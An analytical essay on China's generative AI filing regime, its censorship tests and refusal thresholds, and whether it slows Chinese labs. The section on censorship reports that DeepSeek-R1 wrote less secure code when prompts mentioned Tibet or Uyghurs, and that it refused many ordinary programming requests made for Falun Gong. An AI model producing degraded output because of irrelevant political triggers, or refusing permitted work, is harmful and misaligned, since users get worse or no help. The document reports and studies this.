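# Does China's generative AI filing regime slow Chinese AI development?

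## What companies must file before launching a chatbot in China

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public in mainland China has had to assess the product's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that also enforces online censorship. Analysts disagree about how this regime affects Chinese AI. Some think it handicaps Chinese labs, which must censor their models and wait for approval. Others think the CAC enforces it leniently because the government wants the industry to grow. The dispute matters in Washington, where opponents of AI regulation argue that China will overtake the United States if the United States regulates. That argument depends on how tightly China regulates its own labs and how much this hurts them. American politicians have also cited the Chinese rules as a reason to regulate.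 Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, recalls that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call" when he announced plans to regulate AI. Sheehan complains that foreign commentary on both sides tends to skip the content of the regulations.

### Three sets of rules in eighteen months

The chatbot rules build on two earlier regulations. The first covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what appears in news and video feeds. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were setting the agenda of public discussion. The CAC and three other bodies issued the regulation at the end of 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. It created the algorithm registry, a government database where developers describe how they train and use their algorithms. The second regulation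 covers "deep synthesis", a milder name for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Regulators finished it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules by 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

ChatGPT prompted a third round of rules. The CAC published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. It then softened several of the draft's demands and issued the final text jointly with six other regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has been in force since 15 August 2023.

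### Who has to file

In most cases, two articles of the Interim Measures determine whether a company must file. Article 2 applies the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

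In practice, officials apply that phrase to almost any chatbot the public can use, not just to news sites and social networks. The best English account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of filings and found that the requirement generally covers all public-facing services, including models offered through a programming interface (API). Some industry insiders said officials had also demanded filings for products meant only for business customers.

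Purely internal use does not require filing. According to *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, a company whose staff use an existing chatbot for translation or drafting is a user and has nothing to file. The same holds in principle for a question-answering tool that only employees can open. If the company puts the tool into its own app or website for customers, it may become a provider, even if the tool runs entirely on another firm's model.

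### The two filings

A company usually starts with algorithm registration, the older and easier filing. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of who in the company is responsible for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text that the registry will publish. The 2022 rules allow companies to file up to ten working days after launch, so the drafters evidently wanted to record existing services rather than screen new ones. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed considered registration largely a formality. A company may register the same model twice, as Baidu did with ERNIE, once for the consumer app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

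The text of the Interim Measures adds little to this, since Article 17 only refers back to the 2022 rules. But the CAC also set up a second procedure, which lawyers call the large-model filing, and this is the one companies find hard. According to Bit Wise, it works roughly as follows.

1. The company tests its own model and submits the results in a security self-assessment report. It attaches its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions.
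2. It creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC hands this testing to outside agencies.
3. If the officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
4. Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and the company may launch.

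One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. But some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and such delays are a large part of the case against the regime. The CAC publishes only the successful filings. Two leading scholars disagree about whether the process amounts to a licence or a registration.

Parts of the procedure remain unclear. Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on whether the company or the CAC starts the large-model filing, and on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward the documents. The Guangzhou guide says the provincial office passes the file up to the national CAC, which fits either version. The lawyers also warned that the process kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide to another's three months later.

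### What the model has to pass

No official source describes what officials ask when they log in to a test account, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected politically sensitive and otherwise banned content to come first. The tests companies must run themselves are public and very detailed. They first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard with the same main thresholds, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are among its listed drafting organisations. The standard is only recommended, so it does not bind companies by law, but regulators widely use such standards to judge compliance,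 according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", among them incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other fourteen range from copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets to defamation, breaches of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, gross inaccuracy. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31, and keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it updates every week. The main thresholds in the 2025 standard are these:

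| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| All training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| All training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
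| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark are in the main text. The other figures come from an annex of reference methods.

When a company's staff review answers to 1,000 questions from its bank, the model passes if at least 900 answers (90 percent) are acceptable. Unacceptable answers are those that contain one of the 31 risks, so an ordinary factual mistake, such as the wrong height for a mountain, would not normally count. On the refusal tests, which use 300 questions each, the model may answer up to 15 questions it should have refused and refuse up to 15 it should have answered.

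The last test prevents a model from passing by declining every delicate question. Such a model would do very well on the first 1,000 questions, because a refusal contains no banned content. The questions that a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The company therefore has to train its model to talk about Chinese politics in an acceptable way, which is harder than training it to change the subject.

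The pass marks are averages over all the risks, so a model can pass the test while failing completely on one of them. The standard requires only 50 questions on each political risk in a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 on incitement to subversion, and a model could get all of them wrong and still pass with 75 errors to spare. It might also pass the refusal test. With the minimum of 20 such questions in a bank of 500, a draw of 300 would contain about 12, fewer than the 15 errors allowed. But the model would be very unlikely to pass the officials' own questioning. Meeting the published thresholds is the minimum for the paperwork, but approval depends more on the judgment of the officials using the test accounts.

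### Training a model and releasing it

The filing regime governs the release of a model to users and does not require a lab to get permission before training one. Article 2 exempts development, meaning research and training, as long as the lab does not offer the resulting model to the mainland public. A lab can build a model of any size, test it internally, publish research on it or sell access abroad without a large-model filing.

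The rules still affect development indirectly, because most labs train models in order to release them. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use lawfully sourced data both in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and in later training. The 5 percent limit also applies to this data. The standard counts a whole web domain or open-source dataset as one source, so if 6 percent of a site's sampled pages contain illegal or unhealthy content, the company has to drop the entire site. It must also filter the data it keeps and treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. A companion standard covers only training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.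 According to the summary accompanying the translation, "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

It is hard to tell from the rules how much they limit the capability of a lab's models. Labs make the fixes that officials demand during the large-model filing by fine-tuning, which comes late in development and takes far less computing power than pre-training. The data rules could matter more, because a lab cannot easily make up for data it left out at the start once a model is finished. But companies mostly check their own data sources, and the translators of the 2025 standard question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and replace their models.

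### Changes up to late 2026

The biggest change since Bit Wise's interviews is a simpler procedure for apps built on someone else's model. In 2024 one lawyer reported that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. The CAC has since narrowed the requirement using a criterion other than risk. An app that directly calls a model with a completed filing now only needs to register with the local cyberspace office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, lists 955 such registrations by the end of October, compared with 1,245 full filings. Apps must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use.

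The line between the two routes is unclear. According to 朱 and 吕, a company can write its own prompts or connect the model to its own documents and stay on the lighter route. It may need a full filing if it retrains the model so heavily that it controls a distinct one, but no public rule sets a threshold for fine-tuning. A company usually also needs a full filing if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. The 2024 technical document required providers building on another firm's foundation model to choose one with a filing, but the requirements chapters of the 2025 standard omit that clause.

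The regime has spread to new products. The filings of September and October 2026 include three services that run directly on the phone and one companion service that imitates a human personality. Companion services have had their own regulation since July 2026. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that they need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users.

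Filing has become somewhat easier. Officials in Beijing said in February that individual guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). On 9 November the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings and closed the old algorithm filing system, according to its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Companies that don't file run a greater risk than before, because missing filings were among the first targets of a national campaign the CAC began in April 2026. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its own app until local inspectors told it otherwise.

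The Interim Measures are still provisional. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but, according to Legal 500, no official draft has appeared.

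## The argument that the rules slow Chinese labs

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American AI companies and let China or someone else get ahead. Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding responded on 2 June in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". Xiao and Ding had just reviewed China's language models for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The three argued that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind, partly because China already regulated its own labs much more heavily.

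### Five premises, two of them about regulation

The essay's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Chinese models are far behind. Chinese researchers told the authors that their country's language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years. Some famous models were also less impressive than they looked. WuDao 2.0, from 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it worked by combining several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations.
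2. Chinese labs depend on foreign research. They mostly reproduce and adjust work published abroad, so if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs probably would too.
3. They also depend on American chips. The authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have had far less computing power than good practice called for.
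4. Censorship suits language models badly. Developers cannot cut out one subject precisely, so they have to trade usefulness against political safety, and the penalties in China push them towards safety. One Chinese chief executive joked that the models may not even count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989.
5. China's AI rules are demanding. The deepfake rules of January 2023 oblige providers to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products. The April 2023 draft would also have made developers verify that their training data was true and accurate.

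Only the essay's points about censorship and AI rules concern regulation. Chinese labs would have needed Nvidia chips and foreign research under any rules, and the lag is the effect to be explained. The essay does mention start-ups that moved abroad to escape Chinese regulation, but they also wanted foreign investors and a way around American restrictions. None of this weakens the essay's own argument, because if China is behind for several reasons, Washington can regulate without knowing which matters most. But the essay is weak evidence of how much the rules alone slow Chinese labs.

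Other accounts from the same weeks emphasized money more. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding estimated that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. He mainly blamed commercial pressure, saying that the labs at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet revenue targets while OpenAI and DeepMind had room to experiment. Liu (2023) reported in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* that Chinese researchers saw a gap of one to two generations and named fundraising and data as the obstacles.

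The essay also came out five weeks before the CAC issued the Interim Measures, so Toner, Xiao and Ding could only judge the deepfake rules and the April 2023 draft. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), the draft's training-data clause would have set Chinese companies back by months. Ding expected officials to soften that clause, as they later did. He thought controlling the models' output would be the lasting burden. Companies can't be sure training has removed every forbidden answer, so they also have to screen the output, and Ding called this "a huge burden".

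### Predictions from the final text

In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023), two law professors in China, made a stronger claim. After reading the final Interim Measures, they concluded that Chinese regulators had chosen to slow generative AI, mainly for domestic political reasons.

The main evidence for this argument is how the rules assign liability. The Interim Measures treat a provider as the producer of whatever its model generates, with no exemption for companies that took reasonable care. Article 4 requires "effective" measures, and effectiveness under Chinese law usually depends on results. On this reading, a company that tests its model thoroughly and still lets through a banned answer has broken the rules, so it has good reason to be overcautious. Some Chinese scholars, often with industry ties, had made similar complaints about the April draft. Wang Liming, who helped draft China's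 civil code, warned that strict liability would hinder the technology. Xu Ke, another law professor, said that companies could hardly guarantee that all their pre-training data was legal.

This is a good argument that the rules could be burdensome, but a much weaker one that anyone wanted a slowdown, because governments often accept side effects they would rather avoid. Abiri and Huang list several points on which the regulators gave way to their critics. The burden of the liability also depends on how often officials punish companies for a bad answer, which no one can learn from the text. It may also matter that Abiri and Huang welcomed the slowdown. They hoped it would ease the international race to build AI and give other countries time to think about regulation, so their policy conclusion was close to that of the *Foreign Affairs* essay.

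Neither piece says much about how a rule on chatbots would slow a lab. Qi, in *AI in Chains*, written for ChinaTalk in late 2023, suggested three ways. Filtering would make models worse by narrowing the range of text they learn from. Compliance work would take staff away from fixing bugs and building new versions, especially at small companies, because providers have to repeat the security review after major updates and train and test their data labelers. Users might also stay away, since the rules forbid them to generate harmful content and require providers to report illegal use. A company with fewer users earns less and gets less feedback for its next model.

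Qi inferred all this from the rules and a draft of the technical standard, and added that the slowdown was "not inevitable". Qi's worry that users would switch to foreign chatbots looks like the weakest point. The Interim Measures cover foreign services too, and Abiri and Huang thought this could shelter Chinese companies from competition. OpenAI had also shut down many Chinese accounts by then.

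Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, said that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. If he meant ChatGPT as it was in 2023, DeepSeek proved him wrong when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Even so, R1 might have come out earlier, or been better, without the rules.

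### Months of waiting

Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the testing requirements slowed the release of Chinese models at first. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others saw the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications, much as Ding had predicted in 2023. Sheehan's main argument is that regulation and competition are compatible, so he has no reason to exaggerate the harm. But he doesn't name the companies or give figures, and he adds that enforcement has since become more streamlined.

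Company employees told similar stories to the Western press in July 2024. One at an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times*, in a report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that a team from the CAC came to the office and tested the company's model. The model failed, and "the reason wasn't very clear", so the staff asked people at other companies what to change. It passed the second time, but the process took months. ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI had to go through the same review.

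The preparation may also be heavier than the published rules suggest. A *Wall Street Journal* report from the same week, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said that companies had to write between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the published minimum of 2,000, and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer. For a large company, this is probably more a nuisance than a serious burden. DeepSeek had twenty people writing safety test cases, according to Yu in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, but a start-up might struggle to spare that many.

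Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) suggested, based on that week's reports, that censorship could do more than American chip restrictions to decide the AI race in America's favour. The employees' stories don't support a claim that strong, because they describe how long a finished model waited for release, and a lab can train its next model in the meantime.

Waiting for approval can slow a lab's research if the lab has to release one model before it can train the next. Suppose a large company's AI lab and a small start-up both finish a model on 1 March and have to wait until 1 July for approval. The large company can afford to start its next model immediately, so it loses four months of users and sales but its research does not fall behind. The start-up needs two months of revenue and user feedback before it can train again, so it starts on 1 September instead of 1 May and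 finishes its next model four months late. If every new model needs its own four-month review, the start-up finishes its fourth model a year late.

Alibaba and ByteDance are closer to the large company, as is DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer backed. Moonshot and 01.AI probably had more to lose. Even a start-up could get some feedback while it waited, because many Chinese labs upload their models to Hugging Face, an American site where developers can test and modify them. Yu notes that China blocks the site but the labs use it anyway to reach foreign developers.

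The exits are harder to assess. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Chinese labs released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023. In a field that crowded, dozens of companies could have given up without China losing a leading lab. But one of them might have become another DeepSeek, and there is no way to check.

Companies that moved to industrial applications still used AI. In that 2024 essay, Ding worried less about the invention of new models than about their spread through the economy, which he thought information control might hinder. He pointed to cloud computing, where censorship and data-storage rules had made it harder for small Chinese businesses to use foreign services. If he is right, the rules could harm China considerably without showing up in any comparison of its best models with American ones.

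### Does censorship make the models worse?

A delay ends when the CAC approves the model, but any damage that censorship does to the model itself lasts longer. The evidence for such damage varies greatly by subject.

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) compares Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The difference was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship, rather than just weaker general ability, caused much of it.

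In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. It gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9 percent). On another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of the keywords from the question. This happened most often with questions about courts, politics and history. It never happened with the 22 archive topics about technology and science, or with 20 harmless topics chosen for comparison.

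The true share could be lower or higher than 11 percent because the keyword test is crude. It counts an answer as censored if the answer discusses the topic in different words, and it misses answers that contain the keywords followed by propaganda. Qiu and colleagues also did not test whether censorship had made R1 worse at mathematics or programming.

Yu found much the same pattern in a small test of four Chinese models in early 2024. On questions that did not trigger censorship, the best of them came close to ChatGPT. On sensitive questions, censorship could produce nonsense as well as refusals. When Yu asked whether China had the rule of law, Alibaba's model gave a sensible answer on Hugging Face, but the version on a Chinese platform wrote about "the rule of Frosty" and, in Chinese, "tomato trade".

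Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that censorship also shapes the data a model learns from, so false information spreads into non-political subjects and makes the model less reliable in general. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for what a model picks up from text that has already been through state censorship. An American model trained on Chinese web pages could pick it up too, so this harm would exist without the filing regime as long as China censored its internet.

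The best evidence for spillover comes from computer code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested R1 on fifty programming tasks while varying irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19 percent of R1's programs had security flaws. Lawfare puts the figure for a comparable Western model at 16 percent. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike ran each version of the prompt 250 times, so the increase was about 20 flawed programs. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike downloaded the model and ran it without DeepSeek's online filters, so the behaviour must come from training.

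This is a real effect on a task that has nothing to do with politics, but I would not stretch it far.

CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt. The Tibet figure is among the most extreme, but mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. The company does not know why, but guesses that political training taught R1 to associate these words with bad things, and that this affected its code. Programmers who never mention such subjects should get R1's normal code, which CrowdStrike rated highly.

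If censorship had been holding back R1's general ability, removing it might have made the model better. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about China freely and released the result as Perplexity's *R1 1776*. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the change did not degrade overall performance, but the scores did not jump either. Perplexity did the same with a smaller version of R1 and published the scores in Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*:

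| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship on China-related questions (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |

Retraining almost eliminated the censorship and left everything else the same, so the refusals were probably not suppressing hidden skill in mathematics or science. The result is weaker evidence about Qi's worry over filtered training data, because this kind of retraining does not restore what was filtered out. The smaller model provides no evidence on this point, because it is a version of Llama, made by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. Its original training data never had to meet Chinese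 rules.

To measure how much the data rules hurt a model's performance, a lab would have to train the same model twice from scratch, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data, and compare the results. None of these studies did that, and a Chinese lab short of chips has little reason to use them on the experiment.

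## The argument that enforcement is lenient and helps the industry grow

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argued that the Interim Measures were good news for Chinese AI companies. In her view, the government tightly controls political content but is lenient with the companies in almost everything else, because it wants them to grow. She made this case in an October 2023 essay in The Strategist, *Regulators give Chinese AI companies a helping hand*, and at greater length in a 2024 article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

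### Why the government would go easy

Zhang starts with the government's own interests. The government regulates AI companies, but it also invests billions of yuan in them, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, especially facial recognition. City governments also subsidise AI. In 2026 Shanghai offered vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power, using other firms' models and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A government with this much at stake has little reason to be strict, and it had even less in 2023, when the economy was weak, youth unemployment had passed 20 percent and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips.

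Zhang also thinks the Interim Measures matter more as a signal to investors than as a set of obligations. Many of the clauses only repeat existing law. For example, companies must not infringe intellectual property when they process training data, but no clause defines infringement. Investors badly needed reassurance because a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. A regulation is a more credible promise of support than a speech, since several ministries with different aims have to agree on it first.

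Zhang cites China's foreign investment law as an earlier example. A 2015 draft would have tightened control of the offshore structures through which Chinese internet companies raise money abroad. The final law of 2019 left those provisions out, and many investors took the omission as permission. Zhang expects officials and judges to read the Interim Measures the same way, because their careers depend on following Beijing's priorities. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

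Zhang makes a better case that the rules are lenient than that they help the industry grow. She doesn't show that investors responded to the signal, and Chinese AI start-ups raised almost 50 percent less venture capital in early 2025 than a year earlier, according to a paper by Scott Singer and Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment. Many things could explain that fall, including American limits on investment in China. The subsidies did not depend on the filing regime. The clearest help came from a separate decision by the authorities, who had told Tencent and Ant Group by February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their platforms.

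Zhang also compares China with Europe, where companies face heavy regulation, and with the United States, where they face lawsuits over copyright and privacy. A Chinese lab could face lighter regulation and fewer such lawsuits than OpenAI and still spend far more on political filtering. Zhang and the critics who complain about censorship can therefore both be right.

Zhang does not recommend the Chinese approach. The security assessment concentrates on content, so a model can pass without anyone testing it for dangerous capabilities. Most AI that companies use internally or sell to other businesses needs no assessment. Chinese officials also tend to react late and then harshly. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* describes her view that regulation goes from lax to suddenly strict and back to lax. Alibaba and Tencent grew with little interference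 until 2020, when antitrust penalties hit the industry. She fears that leaders may recognise a serious danger from AI only when it is too late to reverse. Companies that expect a crackdown also have a reason to invest less while enforcement is still mild.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The best evidence for Zhang's reading is how much the CAC gave up between April and July 2023.

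| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No explicit exemption for research or internal use | Exempts research and use that do not reach the mainland public |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
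| Banned output | Provider must retrain the model within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Provider must suspend or end their service | Provider may warn them or limit some functions |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The original data rules would have been nearly impossible to meet. Early Chinese labs used open models such as Meta's Llama, which was trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. Those sites contain information that China censors, as the *New York Times* article *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) explains. Meeting the retraining deadline could also have been very expensive, given the cost of training a large model.

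Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while technology companies lobbied in private, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. Baidu was especially active. It had released Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, so it had a product to protect. Inside the government, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, became a rival to the CAC. It signed the final text second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in the Chinese government. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, titled her analysis of the result "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which summed up the winning side's view.

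Officials also softened the technical standard. Ding recalls in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* that the first version required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources they could never train on, and that later drafts dropped it. He thinks foreign observers underestimate how routinely Chinese companies push back against regulators.

The final rules are milder than the April draft, but the draft was so strict that they could still be burdensome. Singer and Sheehan call the technical standards that followed "highly burdensome". Legal scholars also disagree about the most important change, from a duty to ensure accuracy to a duty to take effective measures. Zhang thinks it moved the rules from strict liability towards negligence, so a company that took reasonable care would not be liable. Abiri and Huang read "effective" as requiring results. The answer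 depends on enforcement, and in early 2024 Zhang wrote that nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for an infringement. That supports her reading, but the Interim Measures were only a few months old at the time.

### What the number of filings can show

The CAC granted its first approvals on 31 August 2023, only sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect, clearing 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, to launch their services. (The figure of 11 comes from Zhang's 2024 article; her earlier essay gives eight.) According to press reports she cites, more than 40 models and applications had approval by January 2024, but the official total was already 64 at the end of 2023.

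The table below combines Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's latest notice. It leaves out the lighter registrations for apps that call a filed model.

| Period | New full filings | Average per month | Total at the end |
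|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

Xinhua reported that 346 generative AI services had been filed by 31 March 2025, including DeepSeek and Ernie Bot (*346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). Singer and Sheehan cite the increase from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign of faster approval, but the comparison exaggerates the change because the 2023 figure covers only four and a half months. The monthly rate rose by about 40 percent in 2024 and by much more in 2025.

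The regulator has approved 1,245 services, so it is not trying to keep generative AI from the public. Local officials also compete over the number of filings. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government advertised that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, 2026). Officials who treat each filing as an achievement have a reason to help companies through the process.

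But the counts are a poor measure of how strict the process is. The CAC publishes neither rejections nor application dates, so the 1,245 filings could have taken a month each or a year each. Nor does anyone know how many models should have filed. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent had filed. This doesn't show that officials were holding back the other 55 percent, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have planned to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the remaining 245 would be about 56 percent. Some of the other unfiled models may have been for business customers only.

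A rising count can even reflect stricter enforcement, since companies also file when it becomes riskier not to. New filings averaged 24 a month in January and February 2026 and 36 in March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In May and June, just after the CAC began its campaign against missing filings and other violations, the average was 60, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The average has stayed above 60 since. Easier procedures probably explain part of the increase, but the timing suggests the campaign pushed some companies to file.

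### Registration or licence?

Zhang and Sheehan disagree about whether the regime is a registration, in which a company informs the regulator and goes ahead, or a licence, for which it has to wait. Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them.

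They disagree less than these statements suggest. In her article, Zhang calls the 2023 rule a "licensing requirement" and says that China was the first country to impose one. She argues that the CAC relaxed it from late 2023, citing interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong that December. But the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed a few months later still described repeated official testing before launch. Sheehan's description is more accurate for companies that offer their own models to the public.

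Zhang's sources may have seen an early form of the lighter process for apps built on a filed model. Local offices do handle that process as a registration. By the end of 2024, 105 applications had used it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Because the regime works as a licence, officials can keep a product off the market. But a licence can still be quick and easy to get, so this does not settle how much the regime slows companies down. Officials also seem to stay involved after launch. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers, much like the CAC's dealings with social media platforms. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to streamline large-model filings and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises". His promise supports Zhang's view of the government's intentions, but it also implies that the costs were high enough to need reducing.

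### Will the leniency last?

Zhang was writing in a lenient period, and Singer and Sheehan argue that such periods end. In their account, China's leaders relax controls on technology when they feel the country is behind and tighten them when they feel it is strong. From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up, and officials mostly left AI companies alone. The crackdown came when Chinese firms dominated facial recognition and leaders thought the economy could withstand it. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, leaders saw that China had fallen behind, just as growth dropped to about 3 percent, and the softened Interim Measures followed. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence.

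A simple version of this theory predicts tighter rules from 2025 on. Singer and Sheehan are more cautious, because confidence and economic growth had moved together in the earlier periods, whereas now Chinese AI looked strong but the economy was still weak.

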